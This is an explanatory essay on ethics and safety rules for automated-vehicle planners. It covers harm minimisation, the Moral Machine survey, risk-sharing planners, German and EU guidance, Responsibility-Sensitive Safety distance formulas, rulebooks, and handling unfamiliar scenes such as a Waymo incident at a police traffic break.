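In another paper from 2014, Goodall proposed that when a crash is unavoidable, an automated car should choose the path that does the least total harm. Under this rule, it should hit the parked car, because damaging a car is much less bad than injuring a person. The rule also determines what the car should do when two children run out.

When the oncoming lane is occupied, whether braking or swerving has the lower expected harm depends on how likely and how severe each collision would be. Suppose that braking in lane leaves a 40% chance of hitting the pedestrian, who may still jump back, and that the impact would do harm of 0.6 on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst injury). Swerving leaves an 8% chance of a head-on crash, which would do harm of 0.75 to each of two people, the self-driving car's passenger and the oncoming driver. The expected harm is 0.4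 × 0.6 = 0.24 for braking and 0.08 × 0.75 × 2 = 0.12 for swerving. A car that minimises total expected harm would therefore swerve, whereas the exceptional driving principles would make it brake.

If the chance of a head-on crash were 20% instead, swerving would have an expected harm of 0.30 and braking would be better. The car would have to estimate that chance within a fraction of a second by predicting how a surprised driver will steer.

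Goodall also describes problems that minimising total harm can cause. A car that must hit one of two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so penalise people for protecting themselves. The approach also ignores fault, so a driver who has obeyed every rule has no better claim to safety than one who caused the crash. Goodall cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who observed that guidelines on radiation exposure combine several ethical approaches, including optimisation and a limit on each person's dose. A similar limit on the risk to each road user might prevent some of these problems, but somebody would have to decide what the limit should be.

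### Asking the public whom to spare

The Moral Machine was an online survey that asked people to choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash, such as killing a pedestrian or killing a passenger. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, based on almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents tended to spare people over animals, more people over fewer and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied between cultures.

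The sample was very large but not representative, because people chose to visit the website. The scenarios also specified who would die, which no real car can determine in advance. D'Amato and colleagues add that American respondents preferred to let the elderly, the obese and people with criminal records die. Designing a planner to follow those preferences would make prejudice a design requirement, although the planner might be unable to detect a criminal record.

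If a car followed the survey's results, its choice in the pedestrian example would depend on who the pedestrian was. The survey is better evidence of what people will find shocking than of what a car should do. Even so, a government that adopts rules against strong public preferences should probably know about those preferences and explain its decision.

### Sharing the risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich, describes a planner that distributes risk among people throughout the drive, not only in emergencies. The paper defines a person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would cause.

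To estimate the harm, they start with how much the collision would change the speed of each party. For party A, which collides with party B, this is

Δ*v*ₐ = *m*ᵦ / (*m*ₐ + *m*ᵦ) × √(*v*ₐ² + *v*ᵦ² − 2*v*ₐ*v*ᵦ cos *α*)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a car weighing 1,800 kilograms hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 20 miles an hour, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 19 miles an hour and the car's by less than one. A curve fitted to American crash records converts the change in speed into a harm between 0 and 1, with separate versions for people inside and outside vehicles. The curve does not account for age or sex.

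The planner first sets aside any path on which someone's risk exceeds a maximum, unless no acceptable path exists. It then adds up three costs:

- the average risk, which favours the least total harm
- the average difference between people's risks, which favours equality
- the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely, which protects whoever would be worst off.

With equal weights, the earlier figures for the pedestrian give the following costs, assuming that both paths exceed the maximum risk and the planner therefore ignores comfort and delay.

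| | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Total cost | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Swerving has a slightly lower cost than braking. A fourth principle gives less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. If this halves the pedestrian's share of the average risk, the cost of braking falls to 0.80 and the car brakes. A small change in the weights could reverse the decision again. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum risk for society to decide.

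The ethical planner was tested in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. In the 100 highest-risk scenarios, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. This suggests that a car can often protect others without adding much risk for its passengers.

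The crash results were less clear. The ethical and selfish planners did similar total harm to people outside the car, perhaps because there were few crashes to compare. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers did not test the responsibility principle, which decides the outcome in the pedestrian example. Still, they did test the planner, whereas D'Amato and colleagues report no tests.

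### German and European guidance

An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving in 2017. The rules put human life above property and animals, so a car following them would hit an empty parked car rather than a person. In an unavoidable crash, they prohibit any distinction between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, which excludes the preference for sparing the young that participants showed in the Moral Machine experiment.

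The commission also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. Those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. This rule clearly protects someone standing on the pavement, but it is less clear whether it protects an oncoming driver, who also creates risk by driving. The commission concluded that genuine dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the situation to standardise.

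Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics.

The European Commission's expert group made 20 recommendations in 2020. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, it treated dilemmas as the extreme end of ordinary risk management and advised developers to follow shared ethical principles for distributing risk. It also wanted pedestrians and cyclists to be protected about as well as other road users. In the pedestrian example, this advice supports comparing the risks on both paths but does not determine which path the car should take.

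The two documents are compatible on many points, and Geisslinger and colleagues present their planner as consistent with both. But a ban on offsetting victims is in tension with a cost function that adds everyone's risks together. One way to reconcile them is to let the car balance small risks before a crash becomes likely, but forbid it to select a victim once someone is almost certain to be hurt. The planner then needs a threshold between the two situations, which is difficult because the car can pass from the first to the other within a second.

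The exceptional driving principles agree with the German rules on personal characteristics and uninvolved people, but they don't put people above property. They differ more from the European advice, because they forbid the risk comparisons that the expert group encourages. Their advantage is that an oncoming driver can know beforehand what the car will do.

### Breaking rules when no crash is imminent

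Most conflicts with traffic law involve no emergency. A driver might cross a solid line to pass a cyclist, keep up with traffic moving slightly over the speed limit, or edge past a red light to let an ambulance through. D'Amato and colleagues would not let a self-driving car do any of these where the rule is explicit. They accept that this may slow the car down, and advise developers who think a rule is pointless to raise it with the regulator.

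Gerdes told Stanford HAI that parts of the industry disagree and favour "naturalistic driving", in which a car speeds if the people around it do. He sees no legal basis for this. A car's records also make such a policy hard to hide. A person who drives at 37 in a 35 zone will probably face no consequences, but a fleet that does so would log thousands of offences a day.

*Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) argues that strictly obeying traffic rules can be more dangerous than breaking one. For example, a car overtaking a lorry may need to exceed the speed limit briefly to get back into its lane before oncoming traffic arrives. The paper builds on the European expert group's recommendation to consider when automated cars might depart from traffic rules.

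A consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales had 178 respondents. Most accepted that a self-driving car might mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, but only about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. Some respondents opposed any speeding because they feared that whatever excess was tolerated would become the new limit, while others would permit speeding for five or ten seconds.

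Since nobody can list every justified exception, Reed and colleagues want governments to define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores how good or bad an action is. The car would choose the action with the highest score, and legislators would revise the formula after public consultation. This gives the decision to people with the authority to make it. But Reed and colleagues offer no worked example, and legislators would have to agree on weights like those Geisslinger and colleagues left open.

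In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about a case in which strictly obeying traffic law is merely inconvenient. An automated car taking its passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids crossing, and no safe passing zone is visible, but the other lane is empty for now.

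Only one expert, the only one with a legal background, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said that it should overtake. They argued that a car following closely could make the cyclist anxious, and that disrupting the flow of traffic could frustrate people and increase risk. From the interviews, the researchers derived three guidelines:

- Safety always comes first.
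- If strict obedience gets in the way of values such as comfort or efficiency, the car should do the practical thing, provided that it remains fully safe.
- The car should obey the law by default and depart from it only within careful limits.

The study is weaker evidence for breaking the rule than it sounds. The analysed questions were about what the people on the road would do, so many experts never said what the car should do. Some expected a human driver to take over and overtake, which can't happen in a car without one. Another assumed that British law applied, which allows drivers to cross a solid line to pass a cyclist riding at 10 miles an hour or less.

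Whether the car should cross a double line to pass a cyclist also depends mostly on the condition "fully safe". Suppose the car is travelling at 30 miles an hour and the cyclist at 15. The car has to gain about 30 metres on the cyclist to pull out, pass and return, which takes around 4.5 seconds. It covers 60 metres in that time, as would an oncoming car at the same speed, so it needs a clear view of at least 120 metres. Road authorities often paint double lines where drivers can't see that far, and an oncoming car may appear within three seconds even if the lane is empty now.

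Ohio lets drivers cross a double yellow line to pass a vehicle going at less than half the speed limit if they can see far enough ahead and stay within the limit. Where such an exception exists, a self-driving car can overtake without breaking the law. This supports the advice to ask legislators to change a bad rule, though they may take years, and robotaxis will need to pass cyclists in the meantime.

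Courtesy raises a different problem because it often benefits someone other than the passenger. Dietrich and Weisswange (2019), of Honda's European research institute, argue in *Distributive Justice as an Ethical Principle for Autonomous Vehicle Behavior* that ordinary driving also distributes safety, comfort and progress among people who share a limited road. They propose that a car consider whoever its manoeuvre would leave worst off, not only its own passenger. A car can often do this lawfully, for example by slowing down to let someone merge. Fairness gives much less support to breaking a rule so that the passenger can arrive earlier, since the passenger gains the time while others, such as cyclists and oncoming drivers, bear some of the risk.

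An ambulance stuck behind a self-driving car at a red light is the hardest case for strict obedience to traffic law. The car may be able to clear the way only by edging into the junction or onto an empty pavement. No collision is imminent, so Principle 1 does not apply, yet the delay could kill the patient. Developers could extend Principle 1 to cover any imminent threat to life, as the necessity defence does, and keep the ban on endangering anyone else. The car would then have to check that the junction or pavement was clear and move at walking pace. Legislators could also write the exception into traffic law, so that human drivers would know what to expect when a driverless car passed a red light.

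## Principles written as mathematics

The exceptional driving principles require a car to keep a duty of care envelope around other people, but they don't specify how large it should be. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, offer a way to calculate it. The three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and they called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It expresses the duty of care as formulas about distance, speed and braking, based on five maxims:

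- Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way if someone else fails to yield.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing another.

Such a formula can apply to situations nobody listed because it doesn't depend on a list of them. The car can work out a following distance from just the two vehicles' speeds and some limits on how hard each can brake or accelerate. The vehicle ahead could be a lorry, a carnival float or a type of scooter invented after the engineers wrote the software. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) even uses the same formula to space aircraft flying one behind another.

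### The following distance, term by term

Suppose a self-driving car is following another car, whose driver brakes as hard as possible. The self-driving car takes a moment to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that moment. It then brakes fairly gently. The gap between the cars must be at least as long as how much farther the self-driving car travels than the car in front before both have stopped.

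Let *v* be the self-driving car's speed and *u* the speed of the car ahead. The self-driving car reacts in time *t*, during which it accelerates by at most *a*, and then brakes by at least *b*. The car ahead brakes by at most *B*. The smallest safe gap is then

*vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

or zero if that comes out negative. The table works it out for two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the self-driving car and 8 for the car ahead.

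| | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled while reacting | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 m |
| Travelled while braking from 21 m/s | 21² ÷ (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
| Less the stopping distance of the car ahead | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | −25.0 m |
| Smallest safe gap | | 40.4 m |

At this speed, 40 metres is about the two-second gap that British learner drivers are taught to keep. But changing only one assumption changes the answer a great deal.

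| Changed assumption | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| The self-driving car brakes at 6 instead of 4 | 22 m |
| The car ahead brakes at no more than 6 instead of 8 | 32 m |
| The self-driving car takes 1 second to react | 57 m |
| The self-driving car can brake at only 3 | 59 m |
| The car ahead can stop instantly | 65 m |

The self-driving car cannot measure the brakes and tyres of the car ahead, so somebody has to choose a value for *B*. The safest choice is infinity, which treats every vehicle ahead as if it were already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values and would allow different ones for wet or icy roads.

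*VLM-CASE* (2026) cites research showing that values fixed during design are unsafe in some conditions and too cautious in others. It proposes using a vision-language model to adapt safety distances to the surroundings. That would help on an icy bridge, but the distances would then be only as reliable as the model's assessment of the ice.

### What the no-collision proof requires

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because they thought road testing would take too long. They aimed for one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they estimated for human drivers. They calculated that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Waymo's fleet, at 4 million miles a week, would need about 144 years to drive that far.

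The proof starts from a moment when the gap to the car ahead is long enough. While it stays long enough, the formula places no limit on the car. Once the gap becomes too short, the car has its reaction time to respond, then must brake by at least *b* until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. The minimum gap given by the formula leaves room for both the reaction time and the braking, so the car cannot reach the one ahead. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes safe again.

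*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this reasoning with a theorem prover, software that verifies a proof mechanically, and confirmed that it rules out collisions along a lane. But the proof holds only if

- the car ahead never brakes harder than *B*, and never reverses
- the self-driving car reacts in time and can brake by at least *b* on that road surface
- the software has the right distance and speeds.

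A chain collision breaks the first condition, because a car that runs into a stationary lorry stops far more abruptly than any brakes could stop it. A self-driving car 40.4 metres behind it that braked at only 4 metres per second squared would hit it at about 32 mph. If the self-driving car could brake at 8, it would stop with more than two metres to spare. The formula requires it to brake at 4 or more, so a cautious value for one assumption can sometimes make up for an error in another.

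RSS also calculates a safe sideways distance, and considers two vehicles in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a car in the next lane can drive alongside. The software works out the limits for each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest, so it doesn't need a list of every possible combination of vehicles. This method is harder to apply at junctions and merges, where roads of different shapes overlap and the limits for two vehicles can contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add definitions for those places.

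"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proves that if every car on a multi-lane road followed its model, none would collide. On a road shared with human drivers, the model guarantees only that the self-driving car will not cause a collision, because a car with vehicles on all four sides has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it.

When someone else drives badly, the car must still take evasive action if it can do so without causing another crash. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* explains that this can mean breaking a rule about lane lines, which the exceptional driving principles also allow.

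Under RSS, if two vehicles collide, the one that failed to respond as the model requires is responsible. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that this can assign blame wrongly when departing from the required response helps someone. For instance, a driver who moves up close behind the car ahead to let an ambulance through has broken the safe distance for a good reason.

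### Agreeing on what to assume

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, addressed these assumptions in its technical standard 2846. A slide in IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the problem using a pedestrian beside the road. The pedestrian could jump in front of a car at any moment, but a driver who always allowed for that could hardly drive down a street. Drivers instead rely on experience to judge what pedestrians are likely to do.

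The standard lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about how other road users might reasonably be expected to move, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It does not specify values for these assumptions. IEEE (2022) excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee that a system using it will be safe. A 2025 amendment covers more scenarios and road users, and a companion guide from April 2025 (IEEE, 2025) explains how to apply the assumptions.

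Developers can take the numbers from recordings of traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) did this for four scenarios. It set limits on other road users' movements based on how often more extreme movements appeared in the data. As with the threshold for "reasonably foreseeable" cut-ins, somebody has to decide how rare a movement must be before the car may ignore it.

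*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that the standard includes no test of whether a car conforms, and that two conforming cars might not be safe together. Suppose two developers each make every kind of assumption on the standard's list. One assumes that no car brakes harder than 6 m/s², so its cars follow at 32 metres. The other builds a car that can brake at 8 m/s². If that car brakes fully in front of one of the first developer's cars, the gap is 8 metres too short.

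### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar model from the chip maker NVIDIA. The model gives each road user a safety procedure, which for a car usually means braking firmly to a stop while holding its course. The software works out all the space the road user might occupy at each moment while carrying out that procedure. If two road users' spaces are about to overlap, each must do at least as much to prevent it as its safety procedure would. For an inattentive pedestrian, the software can assume that the "procedure" is to run in any direction as fast as possible.

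RSS treats lengthwise and sideways distances separately, whereas NVIDIA's model combines steering and braking. According to Nistér and colleagues, this lets a car edge diagonally into a slow queue before it is clear of the car behind, either lengthwise or sideways. The software also assumes that road users may be hidden behind parked vehicles and blind corners, and slows the car accordingly.

Nistér and colleagues keep traffic law in a separate part of the software so that collision avoidance doesn't depend on reading a sign correctly. If a cyclist fails to yield, the car brakes even though it has right of way. They acknowledge that a car could satisfy the model by stopping in the middle of a junction and blocking everyone else. So developers need another way to decide what the car should do when collision avoidance, traffic law and progress conflict.

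### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* how they made such decisions at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the parts supplier Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority. When the car's planning software can't obey them all, it breaks the least important one.

Each rule gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the car obeys the rule and rises as the car departs further from it. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. The temporal-logic version of a traffic rule is either true or false, whereas these scores let the planner choose the smallest violation when it can't avoid one. The planner also uses the ranking of the rules to compare paths. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule on which *x* scores worse, *x*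 scores better on some higher-ranked rule.

Censi and colleagues use a blocked lane as an example. In this simplified version with invented numbers, a van blocks most of the lane, its driver is unloading beside it, and the oncoming lane is empty. The rulebook has three rules: stay a metre away from people, stay in the lane, and keep moving.

| Path | Rule it breaks | Size of the violation |
|---|---|---|
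| Wait behind the van | Keep moving | Stopped until the van leaves |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | Stay a metre away from people | 70 cm too close |
| Cross the centre line | Stay in the lane | 4 seconds over the line |

Each path breaks one rule, so the planner picks the path that breaks the lowest-ranked rule. If that rule is to stay in the lane, the car crosses the line and gives the van driver plenty of room. If an oncoming car then appears, crossing would also bring the car too close to people, so it waits for the other car to pass. If keeping moving is ranked lowest, the car waits behind the van for as long as the van is there.

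Suppose an engineer who is worried about cars blocking the road ranks continuing to move first, staying in the lane second and keeping a distance from people last. The car will then pass within 30 centimetres of the van driver. The planner has worked correctly and the rules don't contradict each other, so the engineer can only find the mistake by looking at how the car behaves. Similarly, Waymo's recall filing raised the possibility that its cars entered closed lanes because they gave too much priority to other hazards.

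The ranking can also be partial. If engineers rank distance from people above the other two rules and leave those two unranked, the planner will never squeeze past, but the ranking doesn't determine whether it should wait or cross the line. Censi and colleagues consider this useful because regulators could fix the most important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to do something, so a developer must complete the ranking before the car drives.

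Strict ranking prevents the trade-offs that weighted penalties allow, but it also makes the smallest violation of a high-ranked rule outweigh any violation of a lower one. If crossing the line left 99 centimetres instead of the required metre, the car would wait behind the van indefinitely. Engineers can prevent this by ignoring tiny shortfalls, but they then have to decide what counts as tiny.

### Tests of ranked rules

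Censi and colleagues tried different rankings on the planner for their research car. In one test, they simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moving slowly towards the car, which was travelling at 21 mph and could not stop in time. When every collision counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the vehicle there at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those that were someone else's, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle.

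The second ranking protects a driver who has done nothing wrong, as the exceptional driving principles do. It also makes the car accept a harder impact to avoid being at fault. That might be defensible between two vehicles, but it could make the car hit a careless pedestrian rather than a parked car, as those principles would.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which belongs to Daimler Truck. They put nine families of rules into four tiers, with safety first, then traffic law, comfort and efficiency, and ran their planner in simulations of 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. On 16 rules about safety and traffic law, the planner scored on average 0.04 percentage points below a replay of the human driver.

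Despite its average, the planner scored 2.9 points lower at keeping off surfaces unsuitable for driving, 2.3 lower on speed limits and 2.1 lower at staying within the drivable area, mostly in the hardest scenes. It also has no specific instruction for 12 of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including those on stop signs and on yielding at crosswalks. It scored well on some of these partly because the situations seldom arose, and a moment when a rule doesn't apply counts as compliance. The simulator also gave the planner the true position of everything around it, which no sensor can do.

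Hajieghrary and colleagues gave violations in higher tiers much larger penalties instead of ranking the tiers strictly, because solving each tier in turn takes too long. A big enough gain in comfort could therefore, in principle, still outweigh a small loss of safety. Even with this faster method, one calculation took 5.74 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph would travel about 115 metres. With a time limit, the planner used the best answer it had found when time ran out. The typical calculation then took 28 milliseconds and the longest took 104.

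The planner logs how far it departs from each rule. In about 2.5% of steps, for example, it gave up some of its collision margin. After an incident, an engineer could use such a log to find out which rule the planner had relaxed, which is much harder with a learned planner.

People don't always agree with a fixed ranking of rules. *ScenicRules* (2026) compared a rulebook's choices between pairs of paths with human preferences, and found that the order that best matched those preferences often depended on the situation. In one scenario, that order put behaving in a way others could understand above some of the rules meant to add safety. This suggests that one ranking may not suit every situation, though it doesn't prove that people's choices were right.

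RSS can also serve as a benchmark for judging crashes. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generated dangerous traffic in simulation and assessed whether each resulting collision could fairly count against the car under test. With RSS as the reference, 97.1% of the collisions could, compared with 88.7% under the fuzzy safety model from UN Regulation 157 and 79.7% under the Japanese manufacturers' model. So for at least 17% of the collisions, the verdict depended on whether the researchers used RSS or the Japanese model.

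### What the formulas leave out

The software can't put a distance or speed into the formula for an object it hasn't detected. An object that it has detected but can't identify is less of a problem. If the object is stationary, a car travelling at 45 mph with the earlier braking figures needs 65 metres to stop, whether the object is a mattress or a canoe. If the object might move, the software must also assume a maximum speed for it, which is very different for a toddler and a motorcycle. Uber's software in Tempe kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier movement, so it would have had poor information about where she was going to put into a distance formula.

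Rules about keeping a distance from objects don't cover every hazard. On a flooded street with no other vehicles, a car could satisfy every following-distance rule and still drive into the water.

The distance formula would stop the car from hitting a police officer in a junction, but it has no term for what a raised palm means. RSS and the Safety Force Field both require caution where something blocks the view. In the Austin crash, the Waymo car hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, so a car following these rules might have moved forward more carefully and avoided the collision, even while disobeying the officer.

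A rulebook can include a rule about obeying officers, but only if somebody thinks to add it. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules for driving in a limited area. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Ranking 200 rules completely means settling 19,900 possible conflicts between pairs. They suggest sorting the rules into a dozen groups, which leaves 66 decisions between groups, plus any conflicts within each group. They put human safety at the top and consider all other priorities among the groups open to discussion, but they want the public and regulators to settle those that affect safety and liability.

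Engineers could add a very general rule, such as "keep the risk to people low", for situations that no other rule covers. The planner would then have to score risk in a scene that its designers never imagined, and it would depend on the same perception and prediction software to do so.

### The cost of excess caution

*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) notes that in one of Waymo's simulation benchmarks, a stationary vehicle gets a collision rate of zero without being safe.

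Milder caution also reduces how much traffic a road can carry. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 45 mph with 40-metre gaps, a lane can carry about 1,590 an hour. With the 65-metre gaps needed if the car ahead could stop instantly, it can carry about 1,020. *SEIDM* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a different car-following model. Its most cautious setting kept cars 103 metres apart and let 925 an hour through, while a less cautious one kept them 76 metres apart and let 1,244 through, but made braking more abrupt.

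Long gaps are also difficult to keep in heavy traffic. Other drivers move into the space, the self-driving car has to slow down to restore the gap, and the drivers behind have to brake too. Joining a freeway is harder still. At 45 mph, a car that needs 40 metres in front and 40 behind requires a gap of about 85 metres, including its own length. If everyone in the lane keeps a two-second distance, no such gap exists until somebody makes room, and the car may reach the end of the slip road first.

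*ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, which it considers desirable for guaranteeing the safety of cars in service. Conservative distances are less clearly desirable in an emergency, because RSS allows a car to swerve only if it still meets its obligations to everyone else. Suppose a mattress falls in front of the car and another car is 30 metres behind in the next lane, travelling at the same speed. If the software assumes that the driver behind will brake at only 4 m/s², that driver needs 40 metres, so RSS forbids the swerve. If it assumes 6 m/s², the driver needs 22 metres, so RSS allows the swerve. The more cautious assumption protects the driver behind from a sudden stop, but makes the self-driving car more likely to hit the mattress.

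## What the car should do when it does not understand

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) opens with television images from Japan in 2011 of drivers who meet a tsunami, turn round and drive away. A car that only kept its distance from other vehicles and obeyed the signs would have carried on into the water. The researchers accept that no list of situations will be complete, and they propose ways to build machines that respond sensibly the first time they encounter something new.

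### General reactions

One proposal is to program reactions as abstract rules, such as "When sensing danger, get away" and "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Engineers then define separately which sensor readings trigger each rule and how the machine carries it out. Under the second rule, a car on a highway reduces its speed, while a delivery robot in a factory can stop. This separation lets engineers add a new sign of danger later, such as a tsunami siren, without rewriting the reaction.

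Slowing down and driving away can conflict, for example when a car faces a wall of water that it can't identify. Engineers therefore have to rank the two reactions, as they rank the rules in a rulebook. Driving away should come first when the software has good evidence of a danger and of where it is coming from. Driving away requires stronger evidence than slowing down, because a car that drives away from something harmless may hit somebody.

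Marron and colleagues also suggest that a machine should probe what it doesn't recognise. A factory vehicle might nudge a large object to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box. A road vehicle can rarely do that safely, but it can wait a few seconds to see whether the object moves, or creep forward for a better view.

The car should also keep track of what it has tried, so that it doesn't keep repeating an action that has failed. It should copy other people where appropriate, since some of the drivers in Japan may have turned round only because the cars in front did. It should be able to ask for help, and engineers should decide in advance whom it asks and what that person will need to know. Bystanders should also be able to help a car that hasn't detected that it is in trouble, for instance by warning it of a danger ahead.

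These suggestions are sensible, but there is little evidence for them. Marron and colleagues compiled the list from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a student workshop, and they do not report testing it on a vehicle.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area, slowing traffic and holding it behind their patrol cars so that debris could be cleared from the road. A driverless Waymo tried to get past. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a video in which the car edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates, and a patrol car swerves into the gap. The Waymo then stayed back with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. A post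 by the television station ABC7, reproduced in Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), adds that the Waymo had been speeding past traffic and at one point had its turn signal on.

CBS News reports that California's DMV cited the incident when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Traffic breaks are routine, so a competent designer could have anticipated this situation and written a rule for it. The incident is still a useful test of the general proposals, because they should protect a car whose designers forgot to write one.

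| Proposal | Likely effect on Interstate 280 |
|---|---|
| Slow down when you cannot understand | Gains time, if the software detects that it doesn't understand |
| Probe | Makes matters worse, because edging towards the gap was itself a kind of probe |
| Notice that an action is not working | Prevents a second attempt after the patrol car closes the gap |
| Copy other drivers | Keeps the car back from the start |
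| Ask for help | Works if the car holds back until the answer comes |
| Let bystanders help | Gives the officers a safer way to instruct the car than driving in front of it |

Copying other drivers would probably have been enough on its own. Marron and colleagues give a similar example, in which a car's lane is empty but the lane beside it has a long queue. The car should infer that something is blocking the empty lane and join the queue.

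On Interstate 280, the software would have had to notice that the road beyond the patrol cars was clear and that drivers who could have used it were holding back. Only the front row of traffic was evidence of this, because the drivers behind had no choice. If half of all drivers would normally take such a gap, the chance that four in a row would leave it is 1 in 16, which is a reason to hold back but hardly proof. Police vehicles at the head of the queue are much stronger evidence.

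Copying other drivers can also mislead the car. A queue for a busy exit often forms beside an empty lane that is open to everyone else, and a car that joined every queue would repeatedly leave the freeway when it should stay on. When the Waymo in Austin passed a stopped school bus in January, five other vehicles did too. A car should therefore copy other drivers' caution more readily than their boldness, because joining a queue needlessly wastes a few minutes, while following others past a stopped school bus could kill a child.

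### Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar

A rule to slow down when the car cannot understand a scene is useless if its software misinterprets the scene with complete confidence. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, who says an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context".

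Marron and colleagues call an object or event unexpected if the system has no category for it or can't match it to the right one. They warn that if software can record objects only by category, it may misclassify a strange object or drop it. It is safer to store an object's properties, such as position and speed, whether or not its category is known. Uber's software in Tempe instead discarded the pedestrian's earlier movement each time it relabelled her.

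The definition would cover a traffic break if the software had no category for one. But the software might not detect that a category is missing, because it can still classify each patrol car as a slow vehicle. Engineers have several ways to look for unfamiliar situations more directly.

One way to detect an unfamiliar scene is to train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their predictions. The scene is probably familiar if five networks predict that a vehicle will be in roughly the same place in three seconds, and probably unfamiliar if their predictions are scattered across three lanes. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and all five might treat a traffic break as slow traffic to overtake.

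Another method measures how far a scene lies from the training data. The software describes the scene with a set of numbers and compares them with the usual values. Suppose it uses two numbers, *x* for how crowded the neighbouring lanes are and *y* for how much open road lies ahead, each in standard deviations from its average. If *r* is the correlation between them, the distance *d* from the average scene is given by

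*d*² = (*x*² − 2*rxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *r*²)

In a traffic break, both numbers might be 2, which is high but not remarkable for either alone. But crowded lanes usually mean little open road, so the correlation *r* might be −0.8. The distance is then 6.3, compared with 2.8 if the numbers were unrelated. The method can therefore detect an unusual combination of ordinary things if engineers or the training process have chosen numbers that capture it.

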